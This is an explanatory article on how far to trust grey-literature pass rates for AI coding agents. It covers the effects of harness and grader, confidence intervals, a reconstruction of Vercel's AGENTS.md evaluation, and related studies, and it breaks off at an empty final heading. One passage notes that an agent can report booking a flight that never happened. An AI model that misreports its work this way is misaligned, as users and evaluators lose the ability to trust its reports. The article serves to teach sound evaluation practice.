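# Judging the credibility of practitioner and grey-literature empirical claims about AI agents

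## What practitioner reports about AI agents are and why they are hard to judge

Grey literature is writing published outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences, such as company reports, blog posts and preprints. It includes most practitioner reports, which are accounts of results by people who build, sell or use the systems they describe. Much of the public evidence about AI agents comes from these reports. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to what they return. A typical report gives a percentage, such as 80 percent of tasks completed, or a gain of ten percentage points after a redesign. Readers have to decide how far to trust that number, often without seeing the tasks or the failed attempts.

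Librarians were the first to define grey literature. Their 1997 Luxembourg definition covers material produced by government, universities, business and industry when publishing is not the producer's main activity. The 2010 Prague revision adds that the material must be good enough for libraries or archives to collect and keep. Software engineering researchers often use a wider definition. *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (Garousi, Felderer and colleagues, 2019) includes any material on software engineering that has been neither formally peer reviewed nor formally published, even emails and tweets. A blog post meets this wider definition but generally not the Prague one, which matters for the dispute described below.

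### Why people rely on them

One reason is speed, because agents change a good deal in the time a journal can take to accept a paper. The journal that published Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen's *How Should Software Engineering Secondary Studies Include Grey Material?*, a paper sceptical of blogs as evidence, received it in June 2021 and accepted it nearly ten months later, in April 2022. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, language models went from 40 percent to over 80 percent within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects.

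Practitioners also see more than researchers do. Garousi and colleagues compare an estimated 23 million software developers with about 4,000 researchers who actively publish in the major journals. A company that runs an agent for customers has logs of the agent's real failures, and Anthropic advises such companies to build tests from their bug trackers and support queues, which outsiders cannot read. One academic surveyed by Rainer and Williams (2020), in *Practitioner–generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research*, called blogs by authors with access to their employer's data "very valuable knowledge" but trusted most other blogs less.

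There is also little sign that AI companies routinely inflate their scores. The research group Epoch AI ran its own tests of models on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and its results closely matched those that most developers had reported. This is good evidence of honest reporting, but it applies only partly to agents, because an agent experiment has many more parts that can vary than a multiple-choice test, where each question has one right answer.

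### How an agent experiment works

Two tests of a model with the same name can differ in ways that affect the score. Epoch AI counts the prompt's wording and the company whose servers supply the model among the things that can shift a score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran their models on the supplier's default settings and warn that those defaults can change from one run to the next. Someone who repeats the test a month later under the same model name may be testing a slightly different system.

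The model then goes into a harness (many papers call it a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and runs it through a task. Vats and Golev put two models into three open-source harnesses and gave each pairing the same 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, switching harnesses changed the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but it changed token use far more (tokens are the word fragments by which suppliers bill). With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, though some of that 40-fold gap may come from the harnesses counting tokens differently.

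Other tests have found larger swings in the score itself. Independent monitoring cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that the harness alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Vats and Golev may have seen a smaller effect because they kept the instructions nearly identical across their harnesses. The size of the effect also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 52,168 recorded runs, found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. A report that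 credits a gain to the model when the harness also changed has therefore not shown what caused the gain.

The machine an agent runs on can also affect its benchmark score. The agent usually works in a container with a memory limit. If the limit is strict, a momentary spike in memory use can end the run, and a task the agent was about to finish is recorded as a failure. Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark under six resource settings to measure how much such limits change the score.

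It also matters how many tasks were used, who picked them, and when. Vats and Golev drew theirs at random from a public set of 200 before running anything, and dropped none afterwards. A company that tests on its own collection may have spent months tuning the agent on them. Some tasks are also broken. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that found tasks requiring a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked for it in only one location, so an agent could do the work properly and still fail.

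A run is one complete attempt, and an agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next. The experimenter therefore has to choose how many runs to make and how to combine the results. If an agent succeeds 75 percent of the time on each task and gets three independent tries, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or 42 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or 98 percent. All three figures describe the same agent, and according to Anthropic's guide, each is appropriate for some purpose. One success is enough for a tool that proposes several solutions, whereas a customer-service agent has to get it right every time. A headline success rate is therefore hard to judge when the report doesn't state which of these figures it is.

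A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another language model (an LLM judge, which makes errors of its own). It may check the agent's closing message or the state of the world afterwards, and these can differ. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Graders can also fail runs that should pass. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

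The last step is to calculate the pass rate, successes divided by attempts, which also requires choosing how to treat runs that crashed for technical reasons. Vats and Golev counted them as unsolved attempts. Another team could discard them and publish a higher pass rate from the same logs.

A quick check is to convert percentages back into counts. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so Vats and Golev's 48 percent for Goose with Qwen means 24 solved tasks, but their breakdown of failures lists 23. The two tables differ by one or two tasks in four of the six pairings, and the main text does not explain why. With the breakdown's counts, the cost finding would still clearly hold, but the largest difference in pass rate would grow from 8 points to 10.

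### What chance alone can do to a percentage

Suppose an agent passes 30 of 50 tasks, which is 60 percent. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the work one cares about, another sample of 50 would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one run each, it is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.069,$$

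or about 7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 46 to 74 percent. The 95 percent refers to the method: if many teams repeated the experiment with fresh tasks and each computed its interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true pass rate. Halving the width takes four times as many tasks. The formula fails near 0 and 100 percent, where it gives an interval of almost no width.

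For percentages near the middle of the range, the formula is accurate enough to check published figures by hand. Vats and Golev resampled their data on a computer and got an interval of 34 to 62 percent for the 48 percent above, and the formula gives the same interval.

Now suppose that a new version of the agent passes 35 tasks out of another 50, or 70 percent. The headline is a gain of ten points. The standard error of a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors:

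$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}+\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{50}}\approx 0.095.$$

The 95 percent interval for the gain therefore runs from about −9 to +29 points. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good. Here it is about 0.29, so two equally good agents would produce such a gap in more than a quarter of experiments. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the new version is no better. With 500 tasks per version and the same percentages, the interval narrows to 4 to 16 points, and the p-value drops below 0.001.

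Giving both versions the same tasks can make the comparison much more precise, because hard tasks then lower both scores. The harnesses Goose and OpenCode, both running the model MiniMax M2.5, scored 38 and 46 percent. Treating these scores as two separate samples would give an interval about 39 points wide for the difference. Vats and Golev compared the harnesses task by task and got an interval 18 points wide, from −18 to 0.

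Small tests can still be useful for detecting large effects. Anthropic tells developers that 20 to 50 tasks are a great start because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A jump from 6 to 16 solved tasks out of 20, for example, is hard to attribute to luck. But the same 20 tasks cannot support a claim that one finished product beats another by five percentage points, which is a difference of one task. Confidence intervals also don't account for a faulty grader or a badly matched harness. Those errors shift the whole interval, and adding tasks narrows it without correcting the shift.

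### The dispute over admitting grey literature to reviews

For years before AI agents arrived, software engineering researchers had been arguing over whether to include grey literature in systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question by a fixed procedure and combine their findings. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, complained that nearly all such reviews in their field left it out, and proposed "multivocal" reviews that would include it after scoring each source for quality. Their example was a review of when to automate software testing, which would have missed much of what working test engineers knew if it had excluded grey literature. They did not want every review to include it, and they conceded that grey sources tend to describe their methods poorly.

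Kitchenham and colleagues re-examined that review of test automation. Of the 46 web articles and white papers it cited, 19 were still reachable in May 2021, and they recovered 15 of the other 27 by searching an internet archive and elsewhere. Two of the sources contained a similar graph of return on investment, so a reader could not count them as independent evidence. Only six of the review's sources reported empirical evidence, and all six came from the formal literature.

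They accept some kinds of grey literature. Theses, technical reports, white papers and preprints have always been admissible, they point out, and leaving them out would bias a review because negative results often never reach a journal. But a review combines primary studies, meaning full accounts of a research question, a method, the results and the limitations, and blog posts seldom contain such an account. They would treat a collection of blogs as a researcher treats interviews, as a source of ideas and experience to consider alongside the studies.

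In one of their examples, two eminent software engineers, Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, wrote in 2001 that a certain way of inspecting software documents caught 35 percent more defects than undirected inspection. A 2009 pooled analysis of the experiments found no clear advantage over other reading techniques. The warning sign was that positive results tended to come from studies whose lead investigator had taken part in the first study of the technique, or which reused that study's materials.

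The 44 researchers who responded to Rainer and Williams's survey rated the general credibility of practitioners' blog posts at 2.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, and had no shared standard for judging them. Respondents with the most trust in blogs cared mainly about the quality of the reasoning, and none of them called a description of the data collection extremely important, while those with the least trust wanted data. Rainer and Williams also noticed that many respondents made claims without reasons or citations, much as bloggers do. They drew up 61 questions for assessing a blog post but attached no scores or thresholds, because a cut-off would set a standard that the field had not agreed on.

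For judging a single claim about an agent, the most useful part of this dispute is Kitchenham and colleagues' question of whether the text reports a study in full. Their preference for certain types of document helps less, because a preprint meets the Prague definition even if it rests on ten tasks and one run, while a company's blog post generally does not, even if it comes with every log file.

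### What the two checklists ask

Garousi and colleagues' checklist has 20 items. Four cover authority: the publisher's standing and the author's affiliation, other publications and expertise. Six cover method: whether the source states an aim, a methodology and its limits, cites good references, addresses a specific question and refers to a particular population or case. Four cover balance, objectivity, vested interest and whether the data support the conclusions. The other six cover the date, links to related work, novelty (two items), impact (measured by citations, shares and similar counts) and the type of outlet. For outlet type, a white paper scores 1 point, a news article or video half a point and a blog post zero.

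In a worked example, five sources on test automation scored 13, 19, 16, 15.5 and 12 out of 20, so all five would clear the suggested threshold of 10. The source with 13 points was an undated blog post. All five, including a consulting firm's white paper, received full marks for having no vested interest and for drawing conclusions that the data supported. Because the item scores are added together, high marks on some items can also offset low marks on others, so a source could score zero on all six method items and still reach 14.

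The other widely used list, Tyndall's (2010) *AACODS Checklist*, comes from librarianship. It groups its questions under authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Each heading has a box for yes, no or unsure, and there is no total score. The accuracy items go a little further than Garousi and colleagues'. They cover whether the author kept to the stated method, whether anyone has peer-reviewed the work, and whether "any data collection" is "explicit and appropriate for the research".

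Both lists cover important problems. A source loses marks if it is anonymous, if it is a vendor's comparison of its own product with a rival's, or if its results are undated, which is a serious flaw when models change every few months. But neither list includes a question about the numbers inside the experiment.

| What moves the result | Nearest item in the 20-item list | Nearest item in AACODS | What nobody has to answer |
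|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Refers to a particular population or case? | Are any limits clearly stated? | How many tasks, and who chose them? |
| Number of runs | Stated methodology? | Stated methodology, and adhered to? | One run or several, and the best or the average? |
| Grader errors | Conclusions supported by the data? | Data collection explicit and appropriate? | How often is the grader wrong? |
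| Harness and budget | Stated methodology? | Stated methodology, and adhered to? | Did both systems get the same tools and spending? |

An expert could read the missing questions into the broad ones, but a reader who ticks "yes" because the post has a section called "Method" will miss them. Tyndall seems to have seen this problem, since the checklist includes an instruction to appraise unpublished studies and trials with the same tools as published ones. Radboud University's library guide, *Using Grey Literature in your Research*, repeats the advice. On that view, readers should judge an agent experiment by the questions they would ask about any experiment, rather than with a checklist for grey literature.

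Relying on authority to judge credibility is also a problem because the renowned sources on AI agents are often the companies that sell them. In *Assessing the Credibility of Grey Literature*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2022) surveyed software engineering researchers in Brazil. In the 34 valid answers, the top sign of credibility was that a renowned source had produced or cited the material.

### Scores and cut-offs in two recent reviews

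Two literature reviews on AI systems used these scores to screen grey sources, and each excluded about one in twenty. *A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied software built around generative AI and used grey literature because academic work on the subject was still scarce. It scored each source on Garousi and colleagues' criteria, mostly with 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for answers in between, and excluded sources with a mean below 0.5, which reduced the set from 112 to 106. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) applied the same cut-off to 39 grey sources and excluded two. It later added three more, and 17 of the final 40 were blog posts.

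The low rate could mean that the earlier screening for relevance had already removed the weak material. Cao and colleagues, for instance, had excluded 652 sources by then, and their rules barred anything written mainly to sell, recruit or train. But the cut-off is also easy to pass. Rasheed and colleagues' adapted list has 12 items, and the original questions it omits include whether the source states its methodology and its limits. A dated blog post by an experienced engineer at a famous AI company could have a clear aim, a specific question, good references, some discussion of related work and a new idea. Even if it scored zero for its strong commercial interest, its outlet and its conclusions that the data do not support, it would still earn 9 points out of 12, a mean of 0.75.

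## Vercel's 100 percent pass rate and the number of tasks behind it

Vercel, a web-hosting company, maintains Next.js, a framework for building websites. A language model learns a framework from its training data, so it does not know about functions added to the framework later. In January 2026, Vercel published *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, a test of two ways to give a coding agent the missing knowledge. The post reports exact pass rates but not the number of tasks. Readers can work out that number from the percentages, and it changes which of Vercel's conclusions they should accept.

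One of the two ways was a skill, a package of instructions and documentation that the agent opens when it decides it needs help. The other was AGENTS.md, a text file in the project's main folder whose contents the model receives on every turn. Vercel put an 8-kilobyte index of the Next.js documentation in this file, listing the folder and file name where each page was stored. The team expected the skill to win.

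With no documentation, the agent passed 53 percent of the tasks. With the skill available, it also passed 53 percent, and in 56 percent of cases it never opened the skill. After the team added an instruction to use the skill, the agent opened it in more than 95 percent of cases, and the pass rate rose to 79 percent. With the index in AGENTS.md, the pass rate was 100 percent.

The post does not name the model either. A screenshot of the results in The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* labels the winning column "Claude.md". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses that file name for the same purpose, so the agent was probably Claude Code.

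### Recovering the number of tasks

With n tasks, the only possible pass rates are 0/n, 1/n, 2/n and so on, so a published percentage can rule out some values of n. Besides the overall pass rates, Vercel reported how often the finished project could be built, passed linting (an automatic check for common coding mistakes) and passed the tests. The two tables contain seven different percentages other than 100: 53, 58, 63, 79, 84, 89 and 95.

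The 95 percent pass rate means there must have been at least 19 tasks, because one failure in 18 gives 94.4 percent, which rounds to 94. All seven figures fit 19 tasks. With 20, 53 percent is impossible, because 10 out of 20 is 50 percent and 11 out of 20 is 55. Of all the numbers up to 61, only 19, 38 and 57 fit every figure. With 38 tasks, every count behind the percentages would have to be even, and with 57 every count would have to be a multiple of three. Either would be a strange coincidence, so 19 is by far the most likely number.

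| Configuration | Build | Lint | Test | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% (16) | 95% (18) | 63% (12) | 53% (10) |
| Skill, no instruction | 84% (16) | 89% (17) | 58% (11) | 53% (10) |
| Skill, with instruction | 95% (18) | 100% (19) | 84% (16) | 79% (15) |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% (19) | 100% (19) | 100% (19) | 100% (19) |

The counts in brackets are inferred, but they are consistent with each other. According to Vercel's *Next.js Evals*, the guide to its public task collection, each task gets a single score of 1 or 0 based on the build, lint and test results. The one build failure and three test failures in the third row can account for at most four failed tasks, and the overall pass rate implies exactly four.

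Vercel's own records also support the count of 19 tasks. Next.js' *feat(next-codemod): add agents-md command for AI coding agents*, the note attached to the code that generates the index, lists 19 tasks by name and reports that the agent passed all of them. It gives no results for the other three configurations, so it is still an inference, though a safe one, that those were run on 19 tasks too.

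The 56 percent figure does not fit 19 tasks, since 10 out of 19 is 53 percent and 11 out of 19 is 58 percent. Vercel must have used a denominator other than 19. The figure could be 32 out of 57 if the agent attempted each task three times, or 10 out of 18 if one record was missing, but we can't tell from the percentage alone.

The same check exposes mistakes in retellings. martinuke0 (2026) described the suite as 15 real-world tasks in *Why persistent context beats on demand skills*. An agent can score 53 percent on 15 tasks by passing eight, but it cannot score 79 percent, because 11 passes give 73 percent and 12 give 80.

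Counts also make small differences easier to judge. Vercel's agent scored 58 percent on the tests with the unused skill and 63 percent with no documentation, and Vercel suggested that an unused skill may distract the agent, but the two scores differ by only one task.

### How uncertain the pass rates are

For 19 successes out of 19, the usual standard error is zero, as if Vercel had shown that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids this problem. It contains every true pass rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed rate:

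$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a perfect score, p̂ is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives the lower end of the interval:

$$1-p=\frac{1.96^2}{19}\,p\approx 0.202\,p,\qquad p\approx\frac{1}{1.202}\approx 0.83.$$

So the 95 percent interval for 19 out of 19 runs from 83 to 100 percent. An agent with a true pass rate of 90 percent would pass all 19 tasks about one time in seven. For other scores, solving the same inequality gives

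$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 10 out of 19 the interval is 32 to 73 percent, and for 15 out of 19 it is 57 to 91 percent.

### Which comparison the data support

The intervals for 79 and 100 percent overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the index beat the skill, because both configurations faced the same tasks. A paired test takes this into account by counting only the tasks that one configuration passed and the other failed. If the two were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other.

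Normally this takes task-by-task results, which Vercel did not publish for every configuration. Here the perfect score makes up for that. The index passed everything, so every task that another configuration failed is a task on which only the index passed. Against the skill with instructions there are four such tasks. The probability that four coin tosses all land the same way, whichever way that is, is

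$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=0.125.$$

The setup with the 100 percent pass rate passed nine tasks that the setup with no documentation failed. If each difference were equally likely to favor either setup, the probability that all nine would favor the same one is 2 × (½)⁹, or about 0.004. The default skill passed 10 tasks, the same number as no documentation, so the result for it is the same.

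The data are therefore good evidence that the index helped compared with no documentation and compared with a skill that the agent had to think of using. A p-value of 0.004 would also survive the usual correction for making several comparisons, explained in a later section. The data don't establish that the index beats a skill that the agent has been told to use. That may still be true, since the agent did better with the index on all four tasks where the results differed, and two more such tasks would have brought the p-value down to 0.03. The number of tasks matters a lot here, because with 38 tasks and the same pass rates, the p-value would have been 0.008.

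Even the 26-point gain from the skill with instructions over no documentation is uncertain. It amounts to five tasks, and the p-value is 0.06 in the most favourable case, where the agent with the skill still passed every task it had passed without it.

Vercel has nevertheless promoted the weaker comparison. Next.js (2026), which announced version 16.2 of the framework in March, cites 100 percent against 79 percent, rather than 100 against 53, as the reason for adding AGENTS.md to new projects by default.

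### Choices made along the way

Vercel changed the test suite during the work. The first version had ambiguous instructions, tests that checked how the code was written instead of what the code did, and too many functions already in the model's training data. The team fixed these faults and added tasks on new Next.js 16 functions. The repairs were sensible, but repairing a test after seeing results can unintentionally favour one configuration. The post does not include the results from before the repairs.

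The 19 tasks are also a selection. Their numbers jump from 000 to 021, and Vercel's public collection had more than 50 tasks at about that time. Judging by their names, around nine of the 19 concern the newer functions, and the rest concern older practices, such as using the framework's own image component. With the index, the agent passed nine more tasks than it did with no documentation. It may have already known the older material and needed help only with the new, but this is a guess without the task-by-task results.

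The team also tried different wordings of the instruction to use the skill. "You MUST invoke the skill" worked worse than telling the agent to explore the project first, and the 79 percent seems to come from the better wording. This helped the skill, so it counts slightly in Vercel's favour. But the team also cut the index from 40 kilobytes to 8 while checking that the score stayed at 100 percent, apparently on the same tasks. Changes tuned this way can fail on new tasks. In *I used autoresearch to improve my AGENTS.md, measured against real tasks*, a developer described a version of the file that looked better on five tasks and then did worse than the original on ten others.

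Something similar happened to Vercel within days. The index included an instruction to prefer looking things up over relying on training. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval* describes a new task that asked the agent to log every request to the console, without mentioning that Next.js 16 has a new file, proxy.ts, for this purpose. With the original instruction, the agent passed 0 percent of the time because it ignored the documentation and created the older type of file. The team tried other wordings until the agent passed six times out of six, using an instruction that said what the model remembered about Next.js was wrong. With only six runs, the true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 61 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent Wilson interval.

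This failure also weakens Vercel's explanation of its result. The team thought AGENTS.md did better partly because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. But the index held only file names, so the agent still had to decide whether to open the files, and on the new task it didn't open them.

Vercel wrote that it had used "retries to rule out model variance", which could mean that it averaged several attempts or counted a task as passed if any attempt succeeded. Vercel's evaluation software, available that same month, allows either. The software's guide recommends running each task ten times, without stopping at the first success, to measure reliability. If Vercel counted any success as a pass, the 100 percent shows only that the agent solved every task at least once. All the configurations had the same retries, so counting this way would not by itself favour the index.

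Vercel also had an interest in the result, since the post advertises a command that installs the index. But the command is free, and the team had expected skills to work better and published the result anyway. This conflict of interest is weaker than that of a vendor testing its product against a competitor's.

### What happened with other models and other tasks

Vercel has since run its suite on many more models, and the results page, Next.js Agent Evals, shows success rates with and without AGENTS.md. In late 2026, the page did not state the number of tasks either, but the same method gives 28 as the smallest number that fits percentages such as 96, 93 and 86.

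The older rows need correcting before anyone compares them with the newer ones because, according to a note, Vercel counts tasks an agent has never run as failures. No agent last measured before September 2026 scores above 75 percent, and eight score exactly 75 percent with AGENTS.md. Since 75 percent of the current 28 tasks is 21, the suite probably had 21 tasks when Vercel measured those agents, and the eight passed them all. Claude Sonnet 4.6's listed rise from 43 to 75 percent would then be a rise from 12 to 21 of the 21 tasks it ran, or from 57 to 100 percent.

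All nine agents whose results date from 6 April passed between three and nine more tasks with the file than without it, so the benefit was not limited to one model. Only two passed all 21 tasks with the file, while MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.5 passed 13.

The size of the gains is less certain. A task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, and according to another note, the AGENTS.md column shows the additional tasks that agents passed with the documentation. If Vercel adds those to the earlier passes, the column can't show any task that the file made worse, and each task gets up to eight attempts instead of four. Suppose the file has no effect, and let x be the probability that four attempts at a task all fail. The apparent gain is then x − x², which is at most 25 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 43 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 gained 38 each, so extra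 attempts alone are unlikely to explain their gains. The other six models gained between 14 and 24 points, and extra attempts could account for much of that.

The finding that agents overlook skills has some independent support. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling outages, compared ways of dividing its coding standards into skills. The designs did equally well when the agent loaded the right skill, but in a handful of trials the agent loaded no skill and worked without the standards.

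Vercel had also written that skills would suit tasks with many steps, such as upgrading a project. Next.js acted on this in version 16.3, withdrawing its skills that only supplied knowledge and adding new ones for workflows. The team tested two of these workflows in Next.js' *test: add adoption skill evals*. On one, the agent met all six criteria with the skill and three with the documentation alone. On the other, it met all seven with the skill and six with the documentation alone. There was only one run of each, graded by an LLM judge, and the team called the results "directional rather than statistically stable". It also read the run without documentation on the second workflow and found that the judge had wrongly passed two of the seven criteria.

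### The ETH Zurich study

The best-known evidence against AGENTS.md files is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai. They tested four coding agents with and without "context files", their term for AGENTS.md and its equivalents. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written context files. They also had each agent write its own context file for every project. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

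The agent-written files lowered the average success rate by about half a percentage point on SWE-bench Lite and about 2 points on the new tasks. The developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points, from 59.6 to 62.0 percent. None of these effects was statistically significant. With 138 tasks and one run each, the standard error of a single agent's success rate is about 4 points, so the study could easily miss a real effect of a few points in either direction.

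The finding on cost is much firmer. Files written by the agents increased the average cost per task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks, both with p-values below 0.001. On the new tasks, the increase ranged from 11 to 50 percent depending on the agent. The run records show that the agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, so they searched more of the project and ran more tests, which probably explains the higher cost.

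The main conclusion of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* changed between versions. In the abstract of the February 2026 version, the researchers wrote that context files "tend to reduce task success rates", but they reported in the body that developers' files had improved success by 4 percent (the 2.4-point gain divided by 59.6). A commenter who appears to be one of the researchers acknowledged in a Hacker News discussion that month that "the significance is unclear". In the later version, the researchers conclude that context files don't improve performance and that neither effect on success is significant. The average results are nearly the same in both versions. Anyone who still cites the study as proof that context files harm agents is citing a conclusion the researchers no longer draw.

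The later version also uses McNemar's test, which for small samples is the coin-toss calculation above. The researchers removed the sections on testing, tooling and project structure from the files one at a time, and compared GPT-5.2's result on each task with its result using the full files. No removal changed the success rate significantly.

### A smaller study of how agents receive the file

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) came closer to Vercel's comparison. It tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with no context, with the whole AGENTS.md file on every turn, and with a set of pages to open when needed. The study used 17 tasks from three Python projects, though Claude Code attempted only 15 of them. Each task was run three times in each condition.

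| Agent | No context | Always present | Opened when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 of 45 runs | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex | 30 of 51 runs | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

The study found no sign of an effect, but it was too small to detect any but a very large one. By Khatri's own simulation, it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57 percent of the time, and reliably detecting 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also puts the largest plausible difference at 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These limits are tight for so few tasks because the agents passed or failed most of them regardless of the condition. Another set of tasks might contain more whose outcomes vary.

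Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files made agents faster, while the ETH Zurich study found no effect on success. Khatri also suggests that these studies disagree because one tested Codex-type agents and the other tested Claude-type agents, and different tasks are difficult for each type. But only one of the four agents in the ETH Zurich study ran on a Claude model. The two studies also measured different things, and a file can save time without making the code more correct.

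### Missing facts and general advice

These studies do not refute Vercel's result, because they tested a different kind of information. Vercel chose functions that were missing from the model's training data and gave the agent their documentation. The files in the other two studies mostly contained general guidance about a project, such as its structure, its style rules and how to run its tests, which an agent can often work out from the code. Khatri examined failures where the agent had nearly passed and found that it had usually made a mistake in design or logic, which no fact in a context file would have prevented.

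Both studies contain hints that a file helps when it supplies something the agent can't find elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the projects, files written by agents raised the success rate by 2.7 percent on average. They also warn that models know Python well, so testing in Python could hide a benefit that would appear with a less familiar language. In Khatri's study, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. When the warning was always present, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, but its pass rate did not improve. That comparison is based on four tasks, and Khatri describes it as exploratory.

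If AGENTS.md helps by supplying missing knowledge, its benefit should shrink as models learn the new functions, and this seems to have happened. Five agents on Vercel's results page in late 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Sol, passed every task with or without AGENTS.md. Newer training data probably explains part of this. Next.js has also included its full documentation in every installation since version 16.2, so a capable agent could find it without being told where to look.

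## Comparing coding agents when identical runs give different results

The results of Vercel's test were uncertain because it had few tasks. Agents add to the uncertainty because they can do a job well in one run and badly in the next with nothing changed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much this matters by having coding agents repeat one job hundreds of times.

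Each agent was given a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. It could run 40 counted experiments to improve the program, then submitted its best version. The researchers scored that version on a million flights the agent had not seen, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scored 0.7148. Because each score was based on a million flights, scoring added very little noise (a standard error of about 0.0005), and nearly all the variation came from the agents and the hosted models they ran on.

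### What three runs can show

The first experiment paired six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with open-weight models and ran each pairing three times. For each model, the table compares the gap between the best and worst harness averages with the typical gap between a single harness's best and worst runs.

| Model | Host | Gap between runs of one harness | Gap between harnesses | Second gap divided by first |
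|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | LunaRoute | 0.011 | 0.032 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | LunaRoute | 0.012 | 0.022 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | LunaRoute | 0.027 | 0.036 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron Super | Ollama | 0.010 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Ollama | 0.018 | 0.019 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Ollama | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1.0 |

Six equally good harnesses would produce a ratio near 1. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, an average of three runs has a standard deviation of σ/√3, or 0.58σ. Six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.53 standard deviations on average, so the six harness averages would span about 1.46σ. Three single runs span about 1.69σ, so the expected ratio is 1.46/1.69, or about 0.9. In the first two rows, the gap between harnesses is clearly larger, but it came from one harness that had used little of its computing budget.

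For the second experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three harnesses on two models, 52 times per pairing. Excluding ten runs that broke the task's rules, the averages for the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so two runs of the same pairing typically differed by more than the highest and lowest averages did.

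The researchers then worked out what someone with only three runs of each would have concluded. They took two pairings on the same model and compared every possible set of three runs from one with every possible set from the other. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of draws, depending on the two pairings. The standard-error formula gives nearly the same answer. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the harness pi beat OpenCode by 0.0053 on average, with standard deviations of 0.0125 and 0.0096. For averages of three runs, the standard error of the difference is

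$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0125^2+0.0096^2}{3}}\approx 0.0091.$$

The true gap is 0.58 of a standard error, and a normal variable falls more than 0.58 standard deviations below its mean 28 percent of the time.

A well-established difference can still be hard to see in single runs. In a third experiment, switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, which is seven standard errors from zero. Yet someone who ran each model once would have found the smaller one ahead 28 percent of the time.

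All of this comes from one task, and the sizes could be quite different on another.

### Variation on a benchmark with 500 tasks

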